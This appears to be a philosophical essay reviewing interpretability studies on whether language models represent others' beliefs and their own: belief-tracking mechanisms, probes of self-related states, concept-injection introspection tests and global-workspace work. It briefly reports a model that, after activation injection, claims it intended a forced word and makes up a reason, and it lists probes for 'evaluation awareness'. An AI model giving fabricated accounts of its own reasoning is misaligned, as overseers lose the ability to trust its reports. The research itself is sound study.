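A probe doesn't show how a model arrives at Noor's belief. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced this process in Llama-3-70B-Instruct and two other models. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and someone asks what Carla believes the cup contains. The model answers in four steps:

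1. It tags each character, container and drink by order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer are "first", and Carla, the cup and the coffee are "second".
2. It copies Carla's tag and the cup's tag to the activations for the word "coffee".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their tags to the end of the text and looks back for a drink with matching ones. It retrieves only that drink's own tag, "second".
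4. It looks back again for the drink tagged "second" and retrieves the word "coffee".

The researchers tested the last two steps with another story, in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. They copied the activations from the end of this story into the original one. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea", because it had already retrieved the word. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. At that stage the activations held only the tag "first", and the first drink in the original story is beer.

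When the text says that Carla can observe Bob's actions, the model also forms a tag for this relation in layers 10 to 23. Between layers 24 and 31, the model uses this tag as it processes the words of the question to retrieve information about Bob from earlier in the text. The model can then answer that Carla believes the bottle contains beer, instead of answering "unknown". Prakash and colleagues couldn't determine exactly what information the model retrieves, but their evidence is consistent with it being Bob's order tag.

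We can use the four steps to explain the answer without mentioning belief. The model could use the same tags to say what Carla poured into the cup. Looking back to who saw whom is more relevant, but it resembles Apperly and Butterfill's minimal theory of mind, which tracks what people have encountered and not how they represent it. Also, nobody in these stories is mistaken, because each container is filled only once and a character either knows what is in it or has no idea. However, Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism generalises to the set of stories that Noor's comes from, and that set includes false beliefs.

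### A belief, or a second cup?

Steele, Wen and Han (2026) made the clearest attempt to separate the content of a belief from its marking as a belief, in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. They used texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They searched for subspaces, small groups of directions in a model's activations, where copying the values from one text to another would change the model's answer.

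One subspace, which the researchers call the value slot, controls the colour. It holds "blue" without marking it as something Anna thinks. If the model stored beliefs separately, a subspace found using questions about Anna's beliefs should have had little effect on questions about the facts. But it was 89 to 95 per cent as effective on those questions as a subspace found specifically for them.

A second subspace, the router, acts at the end of the question and determines which colour the model reports. Steele and colleagues took the router's activations from a text about someone's belief about a different object in a different colour, and copied them into a question that the model would have answered with the cup's real colour. The model then always gave the colour Anna believed the cup to be, never the colour from the other text. A separate router did the same for reality. In OLMo-2-7B,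 removing the belief router cut correct answers about Anna's belief from 96 per cent to zero, while removing the reality router had almost no effect.

The router is the closest thing so far to a marker for other people's beliefs, because it distinguishes the belief from the fact without supplying the content. It also works however the belief came about. In some texts, the model has to infer what Carol thinks from which of two painters she watched. Switching the painter she watched changed the model's answer in 99 per cent of cases, and the inferred colour ended up in much the same slot as a colour the text states outright.

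The router may not be specific to belief, though. A companion study, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), compared beliefs with dreams, films, paintings, the past, hypothetical situations and other contexts in which a cup might have a different colour. A subspace found using "If things were different, the cup would be green" also controlled the colour in the other contexts, and belief was not set apart from the rest. In three small models, the subspace scored between 0.71 and 0.89 on a scale from 0 (no better than a random subspace) to 1 (as good as in its own context).

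This fits the idea of a second world-state. The model may represent the cup as Anna believes it to be in much the same way as yesterday's cup or the cup in a painting, with a tag marking the context each belongs to. But a shared mechanism doesn't rule out a concept of belief. People use similar grammar for "in the film" and "in her opinion", yet they know that only her opinion affects where she looks for her key. If models also represent this difference, they should use information about beliefs differently after retrieving it.

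### What would tell them apart?

Suppose a model reads that the key is in the chest, and that Ben has some other relation to its being in the drawer. Several questions would then separate the two interpretations:

| Case | With only a second world-state | With the concept of belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ben dreamt that the key was in the drawer. | The model has a "Ben" world with the key in the drawer, and may send him there. | People don't usually act on their dreams, so this gives Ben no reason to look there. |
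| Ben has never been told where the key is. | The entry for the key is blank. | Ben is ignorant but not mistaken, so he may ask someone. |
| Ana believes that Ben believes it is in the drawer. | The model needs a world within a world. | The model applies the same concept twice. |
| Ben wants the key to be in the drawer. | The content is the same as if he believed it. | He may move the key there, but he won't expect to find it there. |

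The evidence so far covers only parts of this table. Prakash and colleagues compared knowledge with ignorance, and Zhu and colleagues compared true beliefs with false ones, but neither study compared ignorance with error. Steele and colleagues report that, for beliefs about beliefs, one model reused the value slot and had another router for the nested belief, though they call this result preliminary. *ToMATO* (2025), a set of questions about characters in conversation, covers several types of first- and second-order mental states, but it tests a model's answers, not its activations.

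Steele and colleagues didn't compare any contexts about what someone wants, and this omission matters most for attitude-concepts. If "Ben wants the cup to be blue" used the same slot as "Ben believes the cup is blue" but a different router, the model would have separate markers for other people's beliefs and desires. If it used the same router, the router might mean only "according to Ben", or something even less specific.

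Testing new kinds of false belief would help too. The value slot worked for materials as well as colours, but in nearly all these studies the character either missed a change or is simply described as having a false belief. People also form false beliefs by trusting a liar or by not realising that two descriptions fit one object, as in the task with the pen that is also a rattle. A model could pass that task by using a second world-state that lists the pen and the rattle as two objects, so passing wouldn't settle the question by itself. The model would also have to explain why the person made the mistake and predict what would correct it.

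Predicting behaviour is part of theory of mind. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues list scores for two older models, both of which were better at identifying beliefs than at predicting actions. In stories about false beliefs, GPT-3.5 chose the right belief 69 per cent of the time but the right action only 19 per cent of the time. For GPT-4, the figures were 98 and 81 per cent. A model that can report what Noor thinks is in the pitcher but can't predict what she will pour has at most a limited concept of belief.

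### When the speaker is wrong

In *Belief in the Machine* (2024), Suzgun, Gur and colleagues tested language models on 13,000 questions about knowledge and belief. In some of them, a user says "I believe that...", adds something false, and then asks whether she believes it. The correct answer is yes, and the model doesn't have to track what anyone saw to give it. According to their leaderboard, models averaged 80.7 per cent on tasks about a third person's beliefs but only 54.4 per cent on first-person ones.

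The journal version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, covers 24 models. When the speaker's belief was false, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2 to 64.4 per cent, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90 to 14.4 per cent. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores may not hold for models in use in late 2026.

DeepSeek R1's score of 14.4 per cent on a yes-or-no question is far below chance, which suggests that it was systematically answering a different question. Developers train chatbots to correct users' errors, so the model may have been judging whether the belief was true rather than whether the user held it. If so, the result would show that the model doesn't reliably apply the concept of belief, even when the user has stated the belief, but not that it lacks the concept. Steele and colleagues saw a milder form of this tendency to report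 the facts. When their question mentioned neither Anna nor reality, models gave the cup's real colour at least 75 per cent of the time.

The gap between first- and third-person questions is a bigger problem for the claim that models have the concept of belief. Under Evans's generality constraint, someone who can think that Ben believes something false can also think this about the person she is talking to. A defender could say that the model has the thought but that its training to correct users interferes with its answers. Researchers could check this by probing the model for a representation of the user's belief before it answers.

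High scores on the usual tests are also hard to interpret. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) separates keeping track of events from working out what people believe about them. Once models have a reliable record of the events, the remaining gap in their reasoning about beliefs is much smaller than their overall scores suggested. So a model may fail a false-belief question because it lost track of where the marble was, and may pass largely because it tracked the marble correctly.

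### World models without theory of mind

If a network had beliefs but could not represent anyone's beliefs, the conclusion of the five-step argument would be false. The network trained on Othello is the simplest candidate, because it relies on its model of the board and there is no sign that it attributes beliefs to players. But if it has no goals, it may have no beliefs either, and the argument's first step applies only to systems with several attitudes.

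Language models partway through training provide better evidence. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested two families of models at many points during training. Accuracy on questions about the situation generally rose before accuracy on false-belief questions, and ended up higher. So there seems to be a period when a model can track where the marble is but not where Sally thinks it is.

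Even the later models were inconsistent. In these stories, one character always knows where the object is. When Rivière and colleagues asked Olmo2 13b about that character, its answers still depended on what the other character knew and on whether the question used a verb like "thinks", which doesn't imply that the belief is true.

A similar contrast appears between model sizes. In the companion study by Steele and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B's activations kept the cup's real colour separate from its colour in another context, and probes recovered each about 95 per cent of the time. But when the model had to infer what Carol thinks from which painter she saw, it was 28 percentage points more accurate if that painter came last. It seems to have relied partly on whichever colour the text mentioned most recently. Models with 7 billion weights didn't have this problem. Qwen2.5-3B could apparently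 represent both versions of the cup without reliably inferring who would believe which.

These results count against the five-step argument only if the less capable models have beliefs. A defender can say that they only have representations of a text. To avoid assuming her conclusion, she would then need a reason to deny them beliefs that doesn't depend on their poor theory of mind. Finding that one ability appears before another is also weaker evidence than finding one permanently without the other, because a model might have a rough concept of belief long before it can pass a test.

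### Theory of mind without stable beliefs

Conversely, a model could attribute beliefs well but have no settled beliefs of its own. Some models give unstable answers when answering for themselves. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) finds that readings of truthfulness taken from a model's internal states depend on superficial features of a statement. It also cites earlier work in which small changes to political survey questions completely changed the opinions models expressed.

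Newer models vary widely in how well they keep to what someone has told them. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) measured how often models still followed a stated constraint late in a long conversation. In a sample of 50 scenarios, GPT-5.4 kept 94 per cent of the constraints, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 90 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 62 per cent. Rewording the constraints changed these figures only slightly. But a constraint is closer to an instruction than to a belief, and a model could forget one without any change in its beliefs.

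A model that clearly represented other people's beliefs but had no stable beliefs of its own would be compatible with the five-step argument, which says only that believers need a theory of mind. But sceptics could also use the argument to require that a model pass theory-of-mind tests before anyone says that a probe reads its beliefs. Such a model would weaken that use, because it could pass the tests without having stable beliefs. It would also be awkward for Davidson, who held that a creature can't have the concept of belief without having beliefs.

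None of these studies measured both abilities on the same contents in the same model, but the routers make such an experiment possible. Researchers could remove a model's belief router and check that the model could no longer say where Ben thinks the key is. They could then give it evidence that someone had moved the key, and see whether it changed its own answer and sent people to the right place. If it did, its belief-like states wouldn't depend on that way of representing beliefs. Someone who thinks that having beliefs requires representing them as beliefs could still say that the model represents its own beliefs by some other means.

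## Do language models represent their own beliefs as beliefs?

A language model that needs its belief router to say what Ben thinks might keep track of its own beliefs in some other way. Suppose it answers that the key is in the chest. We might find any of three things inside it:

- a signal that is higher when answers like this one tend to be right
- a use for that signal, such as adding "but check the drawer too" when it is low
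- a representation of the model itself as believing that the key is in the chest

Only the last is a meta-representation in the strict sense. The signal might just track how hard the question is, and the image classifier described earlier used such a signal without any concept of belief.

People can also represent their own beliefs as beliefs without introspecting. If a friend points out that Ana always walks to the drawer, Ana may conclude from this that she believes the key is there. A model could do the same by reading its own earlier answers. Researchers have mostly tested models for introspection, so a model that fails their tests might still be able to represent its own beliefs.

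### Six dimensions of "functional metacognition"

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, claim that models have internal states for six aspects of their own situation. For each one, they wrote 200 pairs of prompts that asked the same question but framed it differently:

| Dimension | One framing | The other framing |
| --- | --- | --- |
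| Evaluation awareness | Someone will score the answer. | A friend is asking casually. |
| Self-assessed capability | The model is a mathematical expert. | The model is small and often makes mistakes. |
| Perceived risk | Errors have serious consequences. | This is only practice. |
| Computational effort | Answer at once. | Take time and show all reasoning. |
| Audience expertise | Explain to a PhD researcher. | Explain to a five-year-old. |
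| Intentionality | Give only a precise, factual answer. | Explore the topic creatively. |

They then trained linear probes to distinguish the two framings using the activations at the end of the prompt. The best probes were right 63 per cent of the time on average in a model with 0.6 billion weights, 85 per cent in one with 14 billion and almost 100 per cent in one with 30 billion.

These probes may just be detecting the wording of the prompt. The words "expert" and "often makes mistakes" are enough to sort the prompts perfectly, without any information about the model. In the 30-billion-weight model, the probes for effort, risk and capability were already 90 to 100 per cent accurate on the output of the first layer, where the model has done very little processing of the question. Also, between 68 and 97 per cent of the variation in how the framings shifted the activations lay along one direction,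 which Li and colleagues interpret as a shared signal that the prompt has changed.

They argue that the probes detect something more general, because probes trained on maths and knowledge questions were 81 per cent accurate on a different set of factual questions, averaged across the Qwen models. But they put the same framings in front of the new questions, so a probe that only recognised the sentence about being an expert would transfer just as well.

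Steering gives better evidence that the model uses these directions. Steering the 14-billion-weight model towards high capability raised its accuracy on maths problems from 25 to 44 per cent. Steering for effort made the 30-billion-weight model's answers 28 per cent shorter and raised its accuracy from 81 to 88 per cent. But a sentence in the prompt can also make a model answer more briefly or more carefully, and steering may do no more than that.

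So the study shows a signal and a use for it, but the signal varies with what the prompt says about the model's reliability, which may be unrelated to its actual reliability. To find a self-representation, researchers would have to keep the prompt fixed and check whether the probe's reading differs between questions the model can answer and questions it can't. They could also compare "You are an expert" with "Ben is an expert". If both gave the same reading, the direction would represent anyone's expertise, not just the model's.

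### Predicting which answer is winning

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, looked at beliefs more directly. If a prompt attributes to an encyclopedia the claim that New York is the capital of France, "New York" competes with "Paris" while the model reasons. To measure this, the researchers copied the model's activations into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and checked which city the resulting text mentioned. They define an answer's *belief dominance* as the share of places in the original run that produce it:

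belief dominance = places that produce the answer / (positions × layers)

With 10 positions and 20 layers, there are 200 places. If 90 of them produce "Paris" and 30 produce "New York", the dominances are 0.45 and 0.15, and the difference is 0.30.

The median difference in favour of the true answer changed with the evidence in the prompt:

| Prompt | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
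| Question only | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| An anonymous Reddit post gives the false answer | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| An encyclopedia gives the false answer | −0.40 | 0.20 |

Both models moved further towards the false answer when the source was more credible, as a believer should. When the researchers amplified the losing answer's activations, the relative scores of the two answers shifted towards it in 67 to 85 per cent of cases, though not always far enough to change the answer. These results are fairly good evidence of a state that responds to evidence and guides output. But "Paris" isn't a complete content, and a model might also produce the word while considering Paris in order to reject it. Averaging over many places reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

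To test for metacognition, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues labelled the dominance scores low, middle or high. They showed the model 30 prompts with their labels, described the labels as its "brain activation" score, and asked it to predict the labels for other prompts. Accuracy ranged from 34 to 54 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether a model would need introspection to do this. They trained linear probes on the vectors for just two words, such as "France" and "Rome", before any layer had processed them. On the factual questions, the probes were right 50 to 57 per cent of the time, compared with 42 to 54 per cent for the models. The labels therefore depend largely on the words themselves, perhaps on how common they are, and a model could learn to predict the labels from the text.

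One reply is that Gemma's predictions depend on its internal state. When Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues injected activations for the false answer and left the text unchanged, Gemma predicted "high" for that answer 47 per cent of the time, up from 17 per cent. Singh and colleagues respond that the model may be working out the label from its representations of the two words, which the injection disturbs. That seems right. The task also asked only for a number from 1 to 3, and a model could get every number right without taking the numbers to measure the strength of a belief.

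### Noticing an injected thought

The best-known evidence for introspection comes from an experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025), in which the researcher decides what the model is "thinking" and then asks about it. Lindsey told Claude models that he could inject thoughts into their activations and would do so on some trials, then asked, "Do you detect an injected thought?" To get the vector to inject for "bread", for example, he recorded the activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for similar requests about other words.

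A trial counted as a success only if the model said it noticed a thought and then named the right concept. This order matters because a model already writing about bread could infer from its own words that something is making it think of bread. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. Injections also didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no.

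Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. A model's report of its state must be accurate, it must depend on that state, and this dependence must not run through the model's own output. The model must also represent the state *as* its own before or while reporting it. Lindsey illustrates this last condition with a model that is steered towards the word "love" and then asked what it is thinking about. It might start with "I am thinking about" because that is a natural way to begin, and then say "love" because of the steering. The report would be true, but the model would not have recognised anything about itself.

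Asking the model whether it notices anything unusual makes this shortcut harder, since a tendency to say "bread" doesn't by itself make it answer "yes". Lindsey considers this indirect evidence for the fourth condition and says he hasn't shown it directly.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B detected an injection 54 per cent of the time and Llama 3.1 405B 32 per cent of the time, again with no false alarms. But neither model identified the right concept more than 14 per cent of the time at any layer, and 75 per cent of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple".

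If the models could identify what the thought was about, their wrong guesses should resemble it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. In another test, they stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer. Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but at later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. So the right word seems to come partly from continued steering, much as "love" did.

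Some of the controls also raise doubts about what a "yes" means. At many layers, the models answered yes as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injection as when asked about themselves. At one of the better layers, Qwen answered yes in 29 per cent of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. It answered yes more often at that layer when asked whether it had received an injection, so there was still an effect to explain.

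Singh and colleagues tested whether models notice injections into their activations in particular or just anything odd. They added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. When Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B could answer only "injection" or "nothing", they often called these trials injections. When the researchers added an option for a manipulated prompt, both models still failed to distinguish manipulated prompts from injections.

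This is a problem for the claim that models detect interference with their activations. It is less clearly a problem for the claim that they represent their own states, since someone can notice that she feels strange without knowing whether the cause is the wine or the heat. Singh and colleagues accept this, but argue more generally that a simple rule could produce the same reports. Suppose a program prints "my activations were altered" whenever the total size of its activations passes a threshold. It would be reliable, and its report would depend on its internal state, but the threshold needn't represent the activations as activations. They suggest looking for a state that generalises to different kinds of abnormal processing, that other parts of the model use as information about that processing, and that researchers can separate from cues such as size. They mention *Mechanisms of Introspective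 Awareness* (2026) as a first step towards such evidence.

Even a perfect score on the injection task wouldn't show that a model can detect its own beliefs. "Bread" is a concept, and a model that detects a thought about bread hasn't detected whether it believes there is bread, wants some, or is imagining it. Lindsey lists representations of whole propositions among the things researchers could try next.

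Another of his experiments comes closer to testing whether the model represents its own attitudes. He showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced it to answer "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident. If he had also injected the concept "bread" into its activations while it read the sentence, it more often said it had meant it, and made up a reason. Injecting the concept after the forced answer didn't have this effect. The model therefore seems to use its earlier activations when it says what it intended. But it could do this by checking whether the word matches what it had been about to say, without representing its earlier state as an intention.

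### Judging one's own grammar

Another way to test self-knowledge is to compare a model's answers to questions about sentences with the probabilities it assigns them. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, did this with 21 open models and pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The keys are in the chest" and "The keys is in the chest". If a model's log probabilities for these are −21 and −25, the difference is 4, so the model assigns the first about 55 times the probability of the second (e⁴). The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better and measured how strongly it preferred one answer.

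Models did well by both measures, but the two measures agreed only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Weak agreement could still reflect some introspection, so Song and colleagues tested whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched another model's. They expected some advantage just because a model is more similar to itself than to other models. To correct for this, they included near-twins, such as copies of one model trained from different random starting weights. After accounting for similarity, they found no sign that a model had better access to its own probabilities than to its twin's.

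*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) notes that this conclusion rests on a failure to find an effect. It suggests that, if the result is correct, the knowledge behind the models' judgements might be factual, like knowing a bread recipe, and separate from the knowledge they use to produce sentences. On this interpretation, a model that says "I find this sentence odd" is stating something it knows about English, and it might be right about English but wrong about itself, like Ana when she says that the key is in the chest and walks to the drawer.

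Singh and colleagues describe a more positive result from Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025), who trained two versions of GPT-4o to choose between different flats, different fridges and other options on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Each person was assigned random weights for five attributes, and the training examples showed the choices but not the weights. When the researchers later asked the models how much each attribute had counted, their answers correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove their choices. Models without the training couldn't guess the weights. Further training in accurate self-report helped the models describe preferences that the researchers hadn't given them.

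Plunkett and colleagues point out that training may have given the models stored facts about their preferences, so they might not be monitoring their decisions. That would count against introspection, but a stored fact such as "I care a lot about price" is about an attitude, so it would still be a meta-representation if the model understands it that way. The original 100 sets of weights are a weaker case for meta-representation because the model could store them as facts about the imaginary people.

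### Available for report

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory in neuroscience that the brain does most of its work automatically but makes a small part of its contents available for many uses. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that this small part is special in people because we can describe it, control it and reason with it deliberately.

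*Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) describes the Jacobian lens, a tool researchers built to find the concepts that a model's activations are "poised to verbalize". It measures how much each activation affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. For example, if a small push along some direction raises the score for "chest" by 3 units per unit of push in one context and by 1 in another, the average effect is 2. If a direction has a large average effect on "chest", the model can readily turn it into that word, even if it isn't about to write it.

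Bownds reports that the resulting set of representations, the J-space, functions as a workspace. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the neuroscientists who developed global workspace theory, place the J-space in a band of the model's intermediate layers.

If this is right, models have a distinction between what they can talk about and what they can't, which any account of self-report would need. It doesn't follow that they represent the contents of the workspace as beliefs. A note on an office noticeboard that reads "The key is in the chest" is about the key, even though everyone in the building can read it. Likewise, a model could have that content in its workspace, reason with it and write it down without representing anything about itself.

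Availability isn't specific to belief either. Ana can imagine that the key is at the bottom of the river, describe the scene and work out how she would get it back, all without believing any of it. Something besides availability has to distinguish what a system believes from what it only entertains. The workspace may also be a poor place to look for whole beliefs, since Dawlah and colleagues found that probes on it could barely tell who was doing what to whom.

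### Saying "I believe"

Chatbots talk fluently about what they think, and at least two explanations for this don't require any inner monitoring. The first is that they learned the phrases from people. Human writing is full of sentences that start with "I believe" or "I'm not sure, but", and Lindsey notes that models can learn from such text how to act like introspective agents. A model might write "I believe" because the phrase suits the conversation, just as the child Bogdan describes says "I think" without understanding thought as representation.

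The second explanation is that the model reports on the world and puts "I think" in front. Unlike the explanation that "I think" is a stock phrase, this one predicts that if researchers change where the model takes the key to be, "I think it's in the chest" should become "I think it's in the drawer". The report would then be accurate and would depend on the state it describes, so it would meet Lindsey's first two conditions. It could also meet the third, because the model needn't have written anything about the key beforehand.

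Some philosophers think that people do much the same, though it might look like a trick. Gareth Evans observed that if someone asks me whether I think there will be a third world war, I consider the same things as I would if they had asked whether there will be one. I think about armies and treaties, not about my own mind. Philosophers call this the transparency of belief, because I see through the question about my belief to the question about the world. Alex Byrne later defended it as a general method: if *p*, conclude that you believe that *p*.

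The method works even when the person is wrong about the world. Suppose Ana considers where the key is, concludes that it is in the chest, and says she believes it is there. If the key is in the drawer, her belief about the key is false, but her report of that belief is true. She can follow the rule only if she takes the key to be in the chest, and that is the belief she reports under the rule.

On this view, a model could know what it believes without a mechanism that scans its activations, and the negative results on introspection would matter much less. Singh and colleagues say that they criticize only the claim that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their hidden states. But transparency still requires the concept of belief. Ana uses that concept when she moves from "the key is in the chest" to "I believe that the key is in the chest". If a model made the same move and understood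 the result, it would represent its belief as a belief. If the model used "I believe" only as a polite prefix, it would just be repeating that the key is in the chest.

The difference shows up with questions for which considering the world isn't enough:

| Question | Answer from considering where the key is now (the drawer) | Is the answer reliable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do you believe that the key is in the drawer? | Yes | Yes |
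| Does Ben believe that it is in the drawer? | Yes | No. Ben may not know that Ana moved it. |
| Did you believe that it was in the drawer before you learned that Ana had moved it? | Yes | No. This is the three-year-old's mistake with the egg carton. |
| Do you want it to be in the drawer? | Yes | No. Where the key is doesn't settle what anyone wants. |

Chatbots sometimes seem to make the mistake in the second row, as DeepSeek R1 did with users' false beliefs. A model that does this would still be very accurate about its own present beliefs. So even perfect accuracy about its current beliefs is weak evidence that a model has the concept of belief.

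The third row would make a better test, but a language model can often reread the conversation and work out what anyone would have believed at that point. Researchers could get around this by combining the egg-carton task with Lindsey's method. They would let the model read that the key is in the chest, edit its activations so that it takes the key to be in the coat, and confirm that the edit worked by asking a separate copy where to look. Then they would stop the edit, tell the original model that the key has been in the drawer all along, and ask where it had thought the key was. A model that reconstructs its belief from the text should say the chest. If the model said the coat, it would be drawing on its own earlier state. If it could also explain that it had been wrong and what it would have done as a result, that would be good evidence that it represents the state as a belief. Researchers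 would still need to check that the edit hadn't just left the word "coat" active.

### If models don't represent their own beliefs

Models may turn out to have and use signals of reliability without representing their own beliefs as beliefs. On the functional view, this would not settle whether they have beliefs. A model could take the key to be in the chest, change its mind when it reads that Ben has moved it, and direct people to the new place, all without representing its own beliefs. Its statement "I believe that the key is in the chest" would still be some evidence of where it takes the key to be, but poor evidence about anything it can't find out by considering the world, such as how it reached its answer.

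On Davidson's view, a model that could never think of its own belief as something that might be false would have no beliefs, and so no desires, hopes or intentions either. The states that Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured would then not be beliefs, however well they responded to evidence and guided answers.

The experiments don't establish that models are in this position, though. A model that attributes a false belief to Noor may have the concept Davidson requires, whether or not it applies that concept to itself when researchers ask about bread. Singh and colleagues conclude only that current evidence is not enough to show that models monitor their own states. To deny that models have beliefs, a Davidsonian would need evidence that models *can't* recognise their own mistakes as mistakes, which none of these studies tested.
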